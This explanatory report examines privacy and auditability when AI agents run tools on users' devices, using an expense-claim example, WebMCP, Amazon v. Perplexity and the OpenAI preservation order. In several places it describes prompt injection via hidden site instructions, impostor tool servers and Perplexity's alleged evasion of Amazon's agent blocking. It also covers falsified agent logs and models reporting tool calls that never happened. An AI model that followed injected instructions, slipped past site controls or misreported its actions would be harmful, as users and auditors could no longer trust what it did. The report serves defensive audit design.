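# Privacy and auditability when AI agents' tools run on users' devices

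## What a server learns when a tool runs on the user's device

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. A user asks for a result, such as a completed expense claim, and the agent works towards it one action at a time, for example by reading a web page, opening a file or filling in a form. Each action goes through a tool, a function with a name, a description and defined inputs. The provider is the company whose servers run the agent's model. The site is the web service the agent acts on, such as a shop, a bank or an employer's portal.

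Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, separates tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, from tools that the developer's application runs. That application may run on a company's server, but it is often a page in the user's browser or a program on the user's laptop. A client-side tool is a function that the model requests and the user's device runs.

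Developers have practical reasons to put tools on the device. UiPath's *Client-side tools*, documentation from a maker of automation software, lists things a server cannot reach: the clipboard, the browser's local storage, the device's location, and the contents of a form on the screen. Letta's *Client-side tool execution*, which documents another agent platform, adds private APIs that a company would rather not expose, and notes that a server-side tool can read a local file only after the user has uploaded it. Local execution also helps privacy because the provider receives only what the tool returns, although that can include whole documents and images. But if somebody later disputes what the tool did, the provider has no evidence except the tool's own report.

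For example, Mara asks an agent on her laptop to file an expense claim for a one-night hotel stay. The agent (A) reads the hotel charge of 84.20 euros from her bank's web page, (B) attaches a receipt from a file on her laptop, and (C) submits the claim on her employer's site. All three tools run on the laptop, while the model that calls them runs on the provider's servers.

### One call, step by step

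The model needs a description of a suitable tool before it can request step A. The client, meaning the browser page or program on Mara's laptop, therefore sends a schema for each tool along with her request. The schema lists the tool's name, what it does and which inputs it takes. The code stays on the laptop. Cloudflare's *Client tools*, the manual for a framework that runs agents on Cloudflare's network, defines a client tool as one for which the server has a schema but no function to execute. The call then goes as follows.

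1. The model emits a call, a short block of structured text with the tool's name, the inputs (here, perhaps, a date range and the word "hotel") and an identifier.
2. The server finds that it has no code for this tool and forwards the call to the client.
3. The client looks up the function with that name and runs it on the inputs.
4. The client sends back a tool result, a message with the same identifier and whatever the function returned.
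5. The server adds the tool result to the conversation, and the model continues, often with another call.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same loop, and so does *Client Tools*, from the documentation of a TanStack library for web developers. TanStack's version adds a second server, which belongs to the application's developer and passes messages between the browser and the provider. That server learns no more than the provider does, because it also has to wait for the browser to post a result.

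In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* prescribes, the whole tool result for step A could be this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "Hotel, 84.20 EUR"
}
```

Anthropic's rules for this message concern its form. The server returns an error unless the identifier matches a call the model made, the result directly follows that call, and any accompanying text comes after the result. The content may be empty. The client sets an optional flag to mark a failed execution, so the server relies on the client even to learn that a tool failed. OpenAI leaves the format of the result to the developer. UiPath is stricter and requires an output schema, which could force the amount to be a number, but both 84.20 and 842.00 would pass.

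At least four different events on the laptop could produce exactly this message. The tool may have read the bank's page and reported the amount it found. Mara may have typed the line herself. Malware may have replaced the amount after the tool returned it and before the client sent it. Or someone may have changed the tool's code, so that a function with the old name now returns a different figure. Mara could type the result without tampering with anything if the client worked like UiPath's ready-made chat surfaces, where a client-side tool appears as a form and the user fills in the fields and submits them as the tool's output. Letta's documentation states that from the agent's perspective a client-side tool "executed normally".

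In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that reads records and returns one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose two possible histories leave the same records R, but the claim is true in only one of them. The verdict V(R) depends only on R, so it is the same for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for one history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues wrote this lemma for audits of company logs, but it also applies to a tool running on a user's device. Here the claim is "the tool read 84.20 from the bank's page" and R is the tool result above.

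A server can still catch a careless forgery. A result would look suspicious if it included an amount that contradicts an earlier result, or if it arrived faster than a bank's page can load. A careful forger will avoid both mistakes, so these checks make forgery harder but don't prove that a given result is genuine.

The documentation of several frameworks leaves this question of trust to the developer. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that a tool-result block from an outside source can misrepresent what a tool returned and steer the model's next step. It advises developers to build the conversation only from material their own application produced. A developer using a client-side tool cannot follow that advice strictly, because the result comes from the user's machine by design. The warning also covers tool calls. In Strands' Python version, an agent that receives a conversation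 ending in a tool-call block runs that tool immediately, without involving a model, so whoever wrote the block chose the tool and its inputs. In the loop that Anthropic describes, the client re-sends the earlier messages, including the model's own output, with every tool result. Unless the provider compares these messages with its own copy, the evidence that the model requested a tool call also comes from the client.

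In Cloudflare's framework, when a client tool and a server tool share a name, the client tool takes precedence for that turn. A log entry that records only the tool's name would therefore not show whose machine ran the code. Mezmo's agent software keeps client-side tools off by default because, according to its documentation, accepting tool definitions from a client means trusting the client to execute them.

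### What encryption and a login establish

TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https", encrypts the traffic between the laptop and the server, so nobody on the route can read the tool result or alter it unnoticed. But TLS protects a message only once the client has composed it. Malware on the laptop changes the amount before then, so the server receives the altered amount over a connection that is working correctly.

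Mara's login ties the message to her account but does not show whether she, her agent or some other program on the laptop wrote the content. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a parallel point about the credentials that companies issue to programs running in data centres. Such a credential "authenticates the container and not the content", meaning that it proves a trusted process is connected but not what that process will do next.

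The employer's site is in much the same position in step C. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) compared the traces that different agents leave on a website. Agents that run in the cloud were recognisable by their unusual hardware. The browser of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores, and that of another service, Skyvern, reported 32. Agents on the researchers' own machine exposed the local browser's version and the machine's ordinary eight cores. A browser extension such as Claude's can also inherit the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in. A site can recognise some tools by their quirks, but without these, the visit appears to come from Mara's usual browser, signed in to her account.

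Most attempts to do better build on two cryptographic techniques, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Even the slightest change to the data gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this message. A signature thus establishes who stands behind a message and that it has not changed since it was signed. It does not establish that the message is true, so Mara's laptop could still sign a false amount.

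### Five questions inside "what happened"

Suppose Mara's employer doubts the claim and asks what happened. A full answer has to settle five separate questions: whether the action was authorised, whether the tool ran, which code ran, whether the result is true, and whether the record is complete. Auditors have long distinguished some of these. The international auditing standard ISA 315, which Zhao and colleagues draw on, separates occurrence (the recorded events took place) from completeness (every event is in the record), and a set of books can satisfy either one without the other.

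Agents often ask before they act and keep a note of the reply, but that note may be weak evidence of authorisation. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address, and its chat window logs a confirmation under a user's account. The firm's policy, however, requires a separate authorisation server to issue a grant naming the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no such grant, so this one email refutes the firm's claim. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, and nothing outside the agent tied it to that recipient and that document. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute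 authorization".

In Mara's case, a logged click on "approve" proves little unless the record ties it to 84.20 euros, this receipt and this portal. No record of approval, however precise, shows what she understood when she gave it. The inputs need particular care because UiPath lets the user edit them when approving, so the tool may run with values that the model never chose. A valid access token, the credential that an application presents in place of a password, does not show that the user wanted the call either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, point out that a call can be correct in form and within the account's permissions and still not be what the user asked for. For example, if the hotel's site contained hidden instructions to claim 842 euros and the model followed them, the employer's server would receive a well-formed claim from a properly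 signed-in employee.

The tool may not have run at all, because a language model can report a result for a call that never took place. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the runtime, the ordinary program that executes tools on the model's behalf, issue a receipt for each execution. The receipt contains a hash of the inputs, a hash of the output, the time and the duration. The runtime seals it with a secret key that the model cannot access, so the model cannot make up a valid receipt for a hallucinated call. Receipts do not protect against a dishonest device, since the runtime and key for a client-side tool are both on Mara's laptop, where Mara or malware with sufficient access could use them. The seal is also a keyed hash rather than a true signature, which means the same secret both makes and checks it, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one.

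The provider can't identify a tool's code from its schema, because the schema fits any function that takes the same inputs. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) recounts the ClawHavoc campaign, in which attackers planted hundreds of malicious add-ons, posing as wallet, trading and productivity tools, in the public collection for OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves. *ProbeID* (2026) measured how altered tools affect an agent's work. Its experiment used tool servers that speak the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, rather than functions in a browser, but the same question applies to both. Across 16 tasks, the researchers gave an agent impostor versions of four servers, then replayed each call on the genuine server with identical inputs. Of the 1,476 calls that they could check this way, 93 (about 6 per cent) had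 returned a wrong value. That share is small, but a single wrong amount is enough to make an expense claim incorrect. The wrong values affected 15 of the 16 tasks, and a measure of whether the agent appeared to complete its tasks did not detect them.

Hardware can help with this question. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Remote attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware or its maker, that establishes for a distant verifier the identity of the code running in the TEE, but not its quality. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) stresses that any assurance of quality depends on how thoroughly the authority that endorsed the code examined it beforehand. A function in an ordinary web page runs outside a TEE, so step A as it stands comes with no attestation.

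Even if the right code ran, its result may be false. The tool in step A reads whatever the browser displays, and a browser extension could have rewritten the amount a moment earlier. The claim "the charge was 84.20" is also ambiguous, because the amount on the screen, the amount the bank's server sent and the amount the hotel finally took can all differ. Hotels often reserve one amount and charge another. Running the right code establishes even less in step B, where the tool can copy the receipt exactly and the file can still be an invoice that Mara edited the night before. Evidence about the software can't show whether the hotel issued the document. Only the hotel, or someone who can ask it, can confirm that.

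Completeness is the hardest of the five, because an omitted action leaves no trace in the record being examined. In another case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's log lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which different staff run, lists four. The log still passes verification. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a later edit would break the chain, and the whole log has a valid signature. Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures and hash chains over the entries a party submits cannot show that the log is complete, because an action the party never recorded changes none of them. The proof assumes that the party may omit actions but never invents any. That assumption does not hold for client-side tools, because a user can type in the result of a tool that never ran.

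Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness, the code that runs the tools, is also the only writer of the record. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its record while writing it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had not produced. The chain verified on all 28. Omissions also happened without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls at once and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps of this or a similar kind. When the researchers altered one item in a record and had examiners read it, the best model noticed about half of the alterations and a human panel noticed 37 per cent.

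A separate ledger did help detect alterations to the record. The researchers ran each agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, which logged the messages between harness and model and the processes the harness started. Comparing this ledger with the record exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The result is strong, but the researchers controlled the sandbox, whereas Mara would control a ledger on her own laptop. The experiment also tested coding agents, not browsers.

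The provider can keep its own copy of every message that passes between client and model. In the same experiment, the copies that a model provider had stored matched the ledger byte for byte. So if Mara later produced a doctored transcript, the provider could expose it. But its copy contains only what the client sent about events on the laptop. Other parties hold some of the missing evidence. For step A, the bank has its own account records and perhaps a log of the page it served. For step C, the employer's site has the claim as it arrived. For step B, a program opened a file on the laptop, and no outside party saw anything until the file reached the portal.

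### Who needs the answers

The provider needs to know whether a tool result is true because the model plans its next action on it and because the provider has to handle complaints. If Mara's claim was submitted for 842 euros, someone will ask whether the model misread a correct result or the tool supplied a wrong one. The provider's own records can show whether the model misread the result it received, but not whether that result was correct.

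*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes a site's aim as admitting agents that act for a user while limiting large-scale scripted abuse. An employer checking claims through a portal has a narrower concern, which is whether the receipt is real and whether the employee stands behind the claim.

Mara may have to show that she approved 84.20 and nothing more, which requires evidence that neither the provider nor her employer can rewrite. She also wants to know what else the agent did on her machine besides the claim. Mezmo warns that a client-side tool runs with all the user's privileges, and compares this to giving the model a command line on every connected computer. To her employer, Mara is the person with a motive to inflate the amount, so evidence she could have produced alone is worth little.

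Auditors and courts come last and usually ask the most specific questions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) lists legal determinations that a plain action log cannot support. Such a log records that something happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. One determination it cannot support is whether protected data left a controlled environment. The log may record a "send" without the category of the data or the kind of boundary it crossed, so an entry for step B would not distinguish a hotel receipt from a full bank statement. Another is whether a human could have intervened, which depends on who had the authority to stop the action and how much time they had. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to fix the policy, the period, the required records and their writers before looking at any evidence. If a record is missing, they advise auditors to report the question as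 undecidable and name the record that would have settled it.

Each second writer is also one more party that holds data about Mara. Zhao and colleagues would have it keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. Zhu and Wang likewise regard a full transcript as unnecessary and sometimes unsafe, and their audit records contain categories and hashes instead of the raw text. Hashes protect short content less than they seem to. There are only a million possible amounts below 10,000 euros, to the cent, so anyone who obtains a bare hash of "84.20" can hash every candidate in about a second and find the match. The usual defence is to mix a long random number into the data before hashing, but someone then has to store that number and keep it secret until an auditor asks for it.

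## Agents in a signed-in browser: WebMCP and Amazon v. Perplexity

Step C of Mara's expense claim takes place in a browser where she is already signed in to her employer's portal. An agent can work there by looking at the page and using its buttons and fields, as a person would. Perplexity, an AI company, built the assistant in its Comet browser this way, and Amazon has been suing the company over it since November 2025. Alternatively, a site's developers can write functions for agents to call through WebMCP, a draft interface for browsers. Either way, the site's server exchanges messages only with the user's own browser, so it has little information for distinguishing the agent's actions from the user's.

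### How a page offers a tool

*WebMCP* is a draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group, one of the groups that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts to work on early ideas. W3C publishes many of the web's technical standards, but the draft carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one. Google nevertheless released a preview in Chrome in February 2026, and websites can join a trial of the feature from Chrome 149 onwards. Another community group warned in notes published through W3C that this kind of momentum could soon make the current design permanent in practice.

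The name refers to the Model Context Protocol. A tool under that protocol usually runs on a server, whereas a WebMCP tool is a piece of JavaScript inside a web page. The page registers it by giving the browser a name, a description, an input schema and the function itself. A tool for Mara's portal might look like this:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "submit_claim",
  description: "Submit an expense claim for the signed-in employee",
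  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      amount:    { type: "number" },
      currency:  { type: "string" },
      receiptId: { type: "string" }
    },
    required: ["amount", "currency", "receiptId"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (claim) => {
    const reply = await fetch("/claims", {
      method: "POST",
      headers: { "Content-Type": "application/json" },
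      body: JSON.stringify(claim)
    });
    return reply.json();
  }
});
```

A call to this tool would go as follows.

1. Mara opens the portal. Her browser downloads the page, runs its code and adds `submit_claim` to the tools available on that page.
2. The browser gives the agent the tool's name, description and schema. The page does not communicate with the agent directly. As Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps*, explains, the browser translates the page's tools into the protocol's format and handles the exchange.
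3. The model chooses the tool and supplies the inputs, as with any other client-side tool.
4. The browser runs the `execute` function inside the page with those inputs.
5. The function sends a request to the portal's server, and the browser attaches the cookie that keeps Mara signed in.
6. The server stores the claim and replies. The function returns the reply to the browser, which hands it to the agent.

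A site can also skip most of the JavaScript by annotating an ordinary HTML form, which the browser then offers to the agent as a tool.

The call in step 4 never crosses the network. specification.website's *WebMCP*, a guide for web developers, describes the agent calling the function and getting its result "all without leaving the tab". The portal's server therefore receives no record of the call. It receives only what the function sends, and a tool that merely sorts a list on the screen may send nothing. For Mara's claim, the request would look roughly like this:

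```
POST /claims
Cookie: session=(Mara's session)
User-Agent: (the browser's usual description of itself)
Content-Type: application/json

{"amount":84.2,"currency":"EUR","receiptId":"r-17"}
```

If the portal's own "Submit" button runs the same code, Mara would produce the same request by filling in the form and clicking it.

With WebMCP, the site supplies the tool's code, whereas in UiPath's or Letta's systems the developer of the agent application does. The employer therefore knows exactly which code it sent to Mara's browser, but not which code ran, because a browser extension or Mara herself can alter the page after it arrives.

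### Whether anything marks the agent

The WebMCP overview by Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, describes no header or other field for the browser to tell a server that an agent made the call. The annotations it mentions carry information from the site to the agent. The security guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends `consequentialHint` for tools with serious or irreversible effects and `untrustedContentHint` for tools that return text written by outsiders. A third annotation, `readOnlyHint`, labels a tool that changes nothing. The site sets all of these annotations, so a dishonest site could label a purchase as read-only.

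Since `execute` runs when something calls the tool, the portal's developers could have it add their own marker to its request, such as the field `"via": "webmcp"`. If the browser is unmodified and the agent cooperates, this would give the employer a fairly accurate count of claims that came through the tool.

The marker would be weak evidence in a dispute, however. A person can run a tool with no agent present, and the tutorial in Freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026) has developers do this to test their work. Mara could therefore submit an inflated claim through the tool and later blame the agent. An agent that clicks through the ordinary form never calls `execute`, so its claim arrives without the marker. Anyone who controls the browser can also add or delete the field before the request leaves. A flag that the browser set for the page to read would have the same weakness, because software on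 Mara's laptop would both set the flag and report it. The server would need somebody outside the laptop to vouch for the browser, as browser attestation proposals suggest.

A site can ask the user directly. Webfuse reproduces a March 2026 version of the interface that includes `requestUserInteraction`, a function that pauses the tool while the user answers a dialog. In June the group was discussing a replacement, `requestUserInput`, as part of work to support agents outside the browser, according to W3C minutes (2026). Such a dialog would help Mara catch a wrong amount before the portal accepts it. But her answer reaches the server only through her browser, so a modified browser could answer "yes" for her.

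### Permissions and tools that ask for too much

Chrome's `tools` permission policy controls which pages can register WebMCP tools. By default, the main page in a tab can register them, and so can embedded frames from the same origin (in essence, the same web address). A frame from another origin, such as an advertisement, can do so only if the main page grants it permission with the attribute `allow="tools"`. An August version of the overview from Chrome for Developers (2026) adds that the page must be isolated by origin, so that its origin stays the same for as long as the tool exists.

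The group also resolved in April to add an `exposedTo` option, which lets a tool's author limit the origins that can access the tool. In the discussion recorded by W3C (2026), one participant worried that an attacker would deliberately embed a site to confuse the agent. These rules protect Mara's portal from strangers' tools, but they don't require the agent to identify itself or establish that Mara wanted it to act.

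The permission policy also doesn't stop a site from asking for too much information. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides by a Microsoft engineer, assumes that an agent inherits the user's identity from the browser and may know the user's browsing history and even payment details. It compares two versions of a shop's tool. One searches for dresses by size and price, and the other also takes age, location and whether the customer is pregnant. A shopper filling in a form by hand would notice the extra questions and could leave, but an agent that already knows the answers may supply them. The shop can then use them to build a profile of a visitor who never signed in.

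WebMCP's *Security Privacy Questionnaire* describes this risk as a new challenge for people who build agents. It says the interface itself exposes no personal information, because the data that flows depends on the tools that sites write. That is accurate, but the user still depends on the agent's judgement. For example, Mara's portal might add an optional field for "other guests in the room". The agent has just read her bank page and the hotel's receipt, so it may be able to fill in the field, and Mara might not see that it had.

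Huang raises a different problem, which is that a tool's name can be ambiguous. A tool named `finalizeCart` could show the final cart or complete the purchase. If the user wanted only to look and the agent buys, the site can blame the agent for misreading the name, and the agent's maker can blame the site for choosing it. Even an accurate log of the call wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides agree on which function ran. Huang noted that this was not really a security concern, but it matters a good deal to the person charged for the purchase.

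He also lists ways for a site, or someone posting on it, to pass hidden instructions to the model. A weather tool's name could include an order to reveal the user's location, and a tool that returns an email could return commands hidden in its text. The group was slow to write up these risks. Di Maio, who reviewed the draft of 27 February 2026 on a W3C mailing list, reported that its security and privacy section contained only a note linking to a separate document. The group still had no formal threat model in May, according to minutes from W3C (2026), and in June it approved a set of security and privacy documents for outside review.

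### Amazon's case for agents that identify themselves

Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to navigate. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon as usual.

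According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, in November 2024 Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it stopped when Amazon objected. Those accounts tied each order to Perplexity. Later orders placed through Comet lacked that link because they came from the customers' own accounts and browsers.

Amazon says it first noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August 2025, and that Perplexity had presented the browser as Google Chrome. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. These are Amazon's allegations, but they suggest that a large site can recognise an agent in a user's browser, and that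 the agent's maker can undo this with one update.

A browser normally sends every site a short description of itself called the user-agent string. Software on the user's machine writes this string, so a site can rely on it only if the software identifies itself accurately. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify the Assistant accurately and was prepared to go to court over it.

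Kaba's letter gives several reasons. A store that can recognise agents can monitor them and restrict those that harm customers. Kaba cites published attacks in which hidden instructions or a malicious link made Comet act against its user, and argues that Perplexity interferes with Amazon's efforts to manage such risks by evading identification. Kaba also complains that the agent may miss the best price or delivery option and cannot add an item to an existing delivery, and that Amazon had to spend money tracing Comet's activity and building barriers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps when the company blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026. On that view, an app that takes orders for a restaurant should do so openly and accept the restaurant's refusal.

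The security argument is stronger than the one about prices and deliveries. If attackers take over an agent, a store that knows which sessions involve that agent can warn the customers or suspend their orders. Customers can decide for themselves whether an assistant shops well enough. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Perplexity said in a statement quoted by The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. Labeling an agent's sessions would help Amazon protect customers but also let it block their agents, so a company in Perplexity's position has a strong incentive not to use the label.

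### Perplexity's case for the user's agent

Perplexity answers that an agent working for a user acts with that user's rights. In its opening brief to the appeals court, reported in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), it argued that the agent acts no differently from a person who visits the store in a browser. It compared the agent to Apple's Safari, which fills in an address and payment details at the checkout, though nobody regards Apple as visiting the store. Amazon replied that Comet does far more than a traditional browser and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

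Perplexity also argues that credentials stay on the user's device, which would mean the company holds no store of passwords for attackers to steal. In the letter, Kaba points out that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Both can be true, since a company may reserve rights that its software doesn't use. Even if passwords stay local, other personal data can leave the device. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers in order to work, and a screenshot of a signed-in page can show a name, a delivery address and past orders.

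Two Comet users have since challenged Perplexity's account of what stays on the device in a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. They allege that extensions bundled with Comet sent Perplexity device identifiers and the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history and when they had not opened the Assistant. Perplexity's privacy notice states that Comet stores certain browsing information locally and that the company does not access it. No court has ruled on the allegations. One plaintiff had used Comet to research legal strategies in child custody proceedings, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. A page's address can reveal a search like that even if the page's contents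 never leave the laptop.

### What the courts decided

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute, both of which concern access to a computer without permission. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party while the case continues. She read the laws to mean that a user's permission might not be enough if the website had forbidden agents, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect and vacated it on 4 August.

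WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the appeals judges' reasoning. The judges first considered which computers had communicated with Amazon's. Only the browser requests pages from Amazon's servers. The Assistant analyses what the browser has already displayed and exchanges information with Perplexity's servers, which never contact Amazon's. The judges then concluded that Perplexity had not used the Assistant as an instrument to gain access, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant could not be the one gaining access either, since the statute punishes persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges therefore attributed the access to the user. The California claim failed for the same reason.

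Earlier cases supported both sides. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, but, as Ropes & Gray note, the judges in that case largely assumed that the company had gained access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* a district court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but neither Perplexity's servers nor BrandTotal's contacted the site. The judges in Amazon's case also worried that, because the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a civil one, Amazon's reading might make it a crime for a user to help an unauthorised agent into the store.

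The judges limited their holding to "access" under these statutes, on the record before them, and wrote that they were not establishing a legal regime for agents. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but warned that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. If it is the users who gain access, Amazon might bring claims against them. A statutory right to use one's own agent would reduce that risk.

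The judges ruled on who is legally responsible for access, not on who made a particular purchase. They didn't need to know whether a customer or the Assistant had clicked "Buy", because either click would count as the user's access. They also took the technical facts largely on trust. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the opinion's clearest account of Comet's architecture came from a brief supporting Perplexity, filed by the digital-rights group EFF (2026), Mozilla and three other organisations. The judges found that account consistent with what both companies had told them.

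Amazon has since disputed part of that account. It asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more heavily on contract law. According to Constantin, it accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted.

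At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The statute can apply to employees because they are people, unlike the Assistant. By 1 December the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims and allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The version of the software matters under the appeals court's reasoning, because the facts that court considered did not include an assistant that contacted Amazon from Perplexity's own servers. As of December 2026, the district court had not decided whether Perplexity is liable on Amazon's remaining claims.

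The August ruling has already changed legal advice. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that makers of agents avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites where the agents act. Companies that follow this advice will move more of the work into users' browsers. This reduces their exposure under the CFAA, but fewer actions will leave server records that could later show whether the agent or the user took them.

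### What the employer's server could establish about step C

Suppose the portal receives a claim from Mara for 842 euros instead of 84.20, and she says the agent made the mistake. The server's log can show that a request for 842 euros with a particular file attached arrived at 21:14, under her session and from her home network. Mara cannot rewrite that log. If the employer has kept it properly, it can also show that no other claim arrived that evening. The log would then be a complete record of the claims the portal received, but it would not cover what happened on her laptop.

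The employer can't tell from the log who chose the amount. Mara may have typed it, an agent like Comet's may have typed it into the form, or a model may have passed it to `submit_claim`. The first two could produce identical requests, and the third would differ only by a marker that Mara's browser can add or remove. Timing is only a hint, because an agent can wait before acting and a person can fill in a field quickly by pasting. The employer could also ask the provider for its record of the model's output. A tool call for 842 euros in that record would support Mara's story, but its absence would not rule out another agent or program.

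The employer could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for confirmation somewhere the agent can't reach. The portal might send the amount and the name of the receipt file to Mara's phone and accept the claim only after she approves them there. Her approval would be good evidence that somebody holding her unlocked phone had agreed to 842 euros, whether she or the agent had filled in the form. The employer wouldn't need to detect agents or record her browsing. But each claim would take her a few seconds longer, and she may learn to press "approve" without reading the amount.

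## What changes when the company holds the record: Meta's Muse and the ChatGPT preservation order

Mara's employer might ask the provider for its record of the model's output, and so might others, for reasons unrelated to her expense claim. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case to which those users were not parties. The order is a strong privacy argument for running tools on the user's device, because a court can't make a company preserve data it never received. Muse, the agent that Meta released in September 2026, instead keeps the user's files, passwords and working browser on Meta's computers. Meta can therefore learn far more about its users, but it can also more easily find out what the agent did.

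### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of unlawfully using and reproducing their work. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order of 13 May 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), recounts the dispute over those deletions. In January, Wang had refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and had asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would set those chats aside without a court order, and the publishers had given her reason to think there were a great many such chats.

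She therefore ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later, Wang denied OpenAI's first request to reconsider but allowed the company to ask again.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, as Wang clarified on 27 May, or ChatGPT Edu. It also did not cover API customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement, because OpenAI never logs their inputs and outputs and so had nothing to preserve.

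If Mara's agent had used an OpenAI model through the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have kept the amount and the receipt's identifier in its logs instead of deleting them after 30 days, because both were in the model's call to submit her claim, which is output. The logs would not have included the rest of her bank page, because the tool on her laptop returned only the hotel charge.

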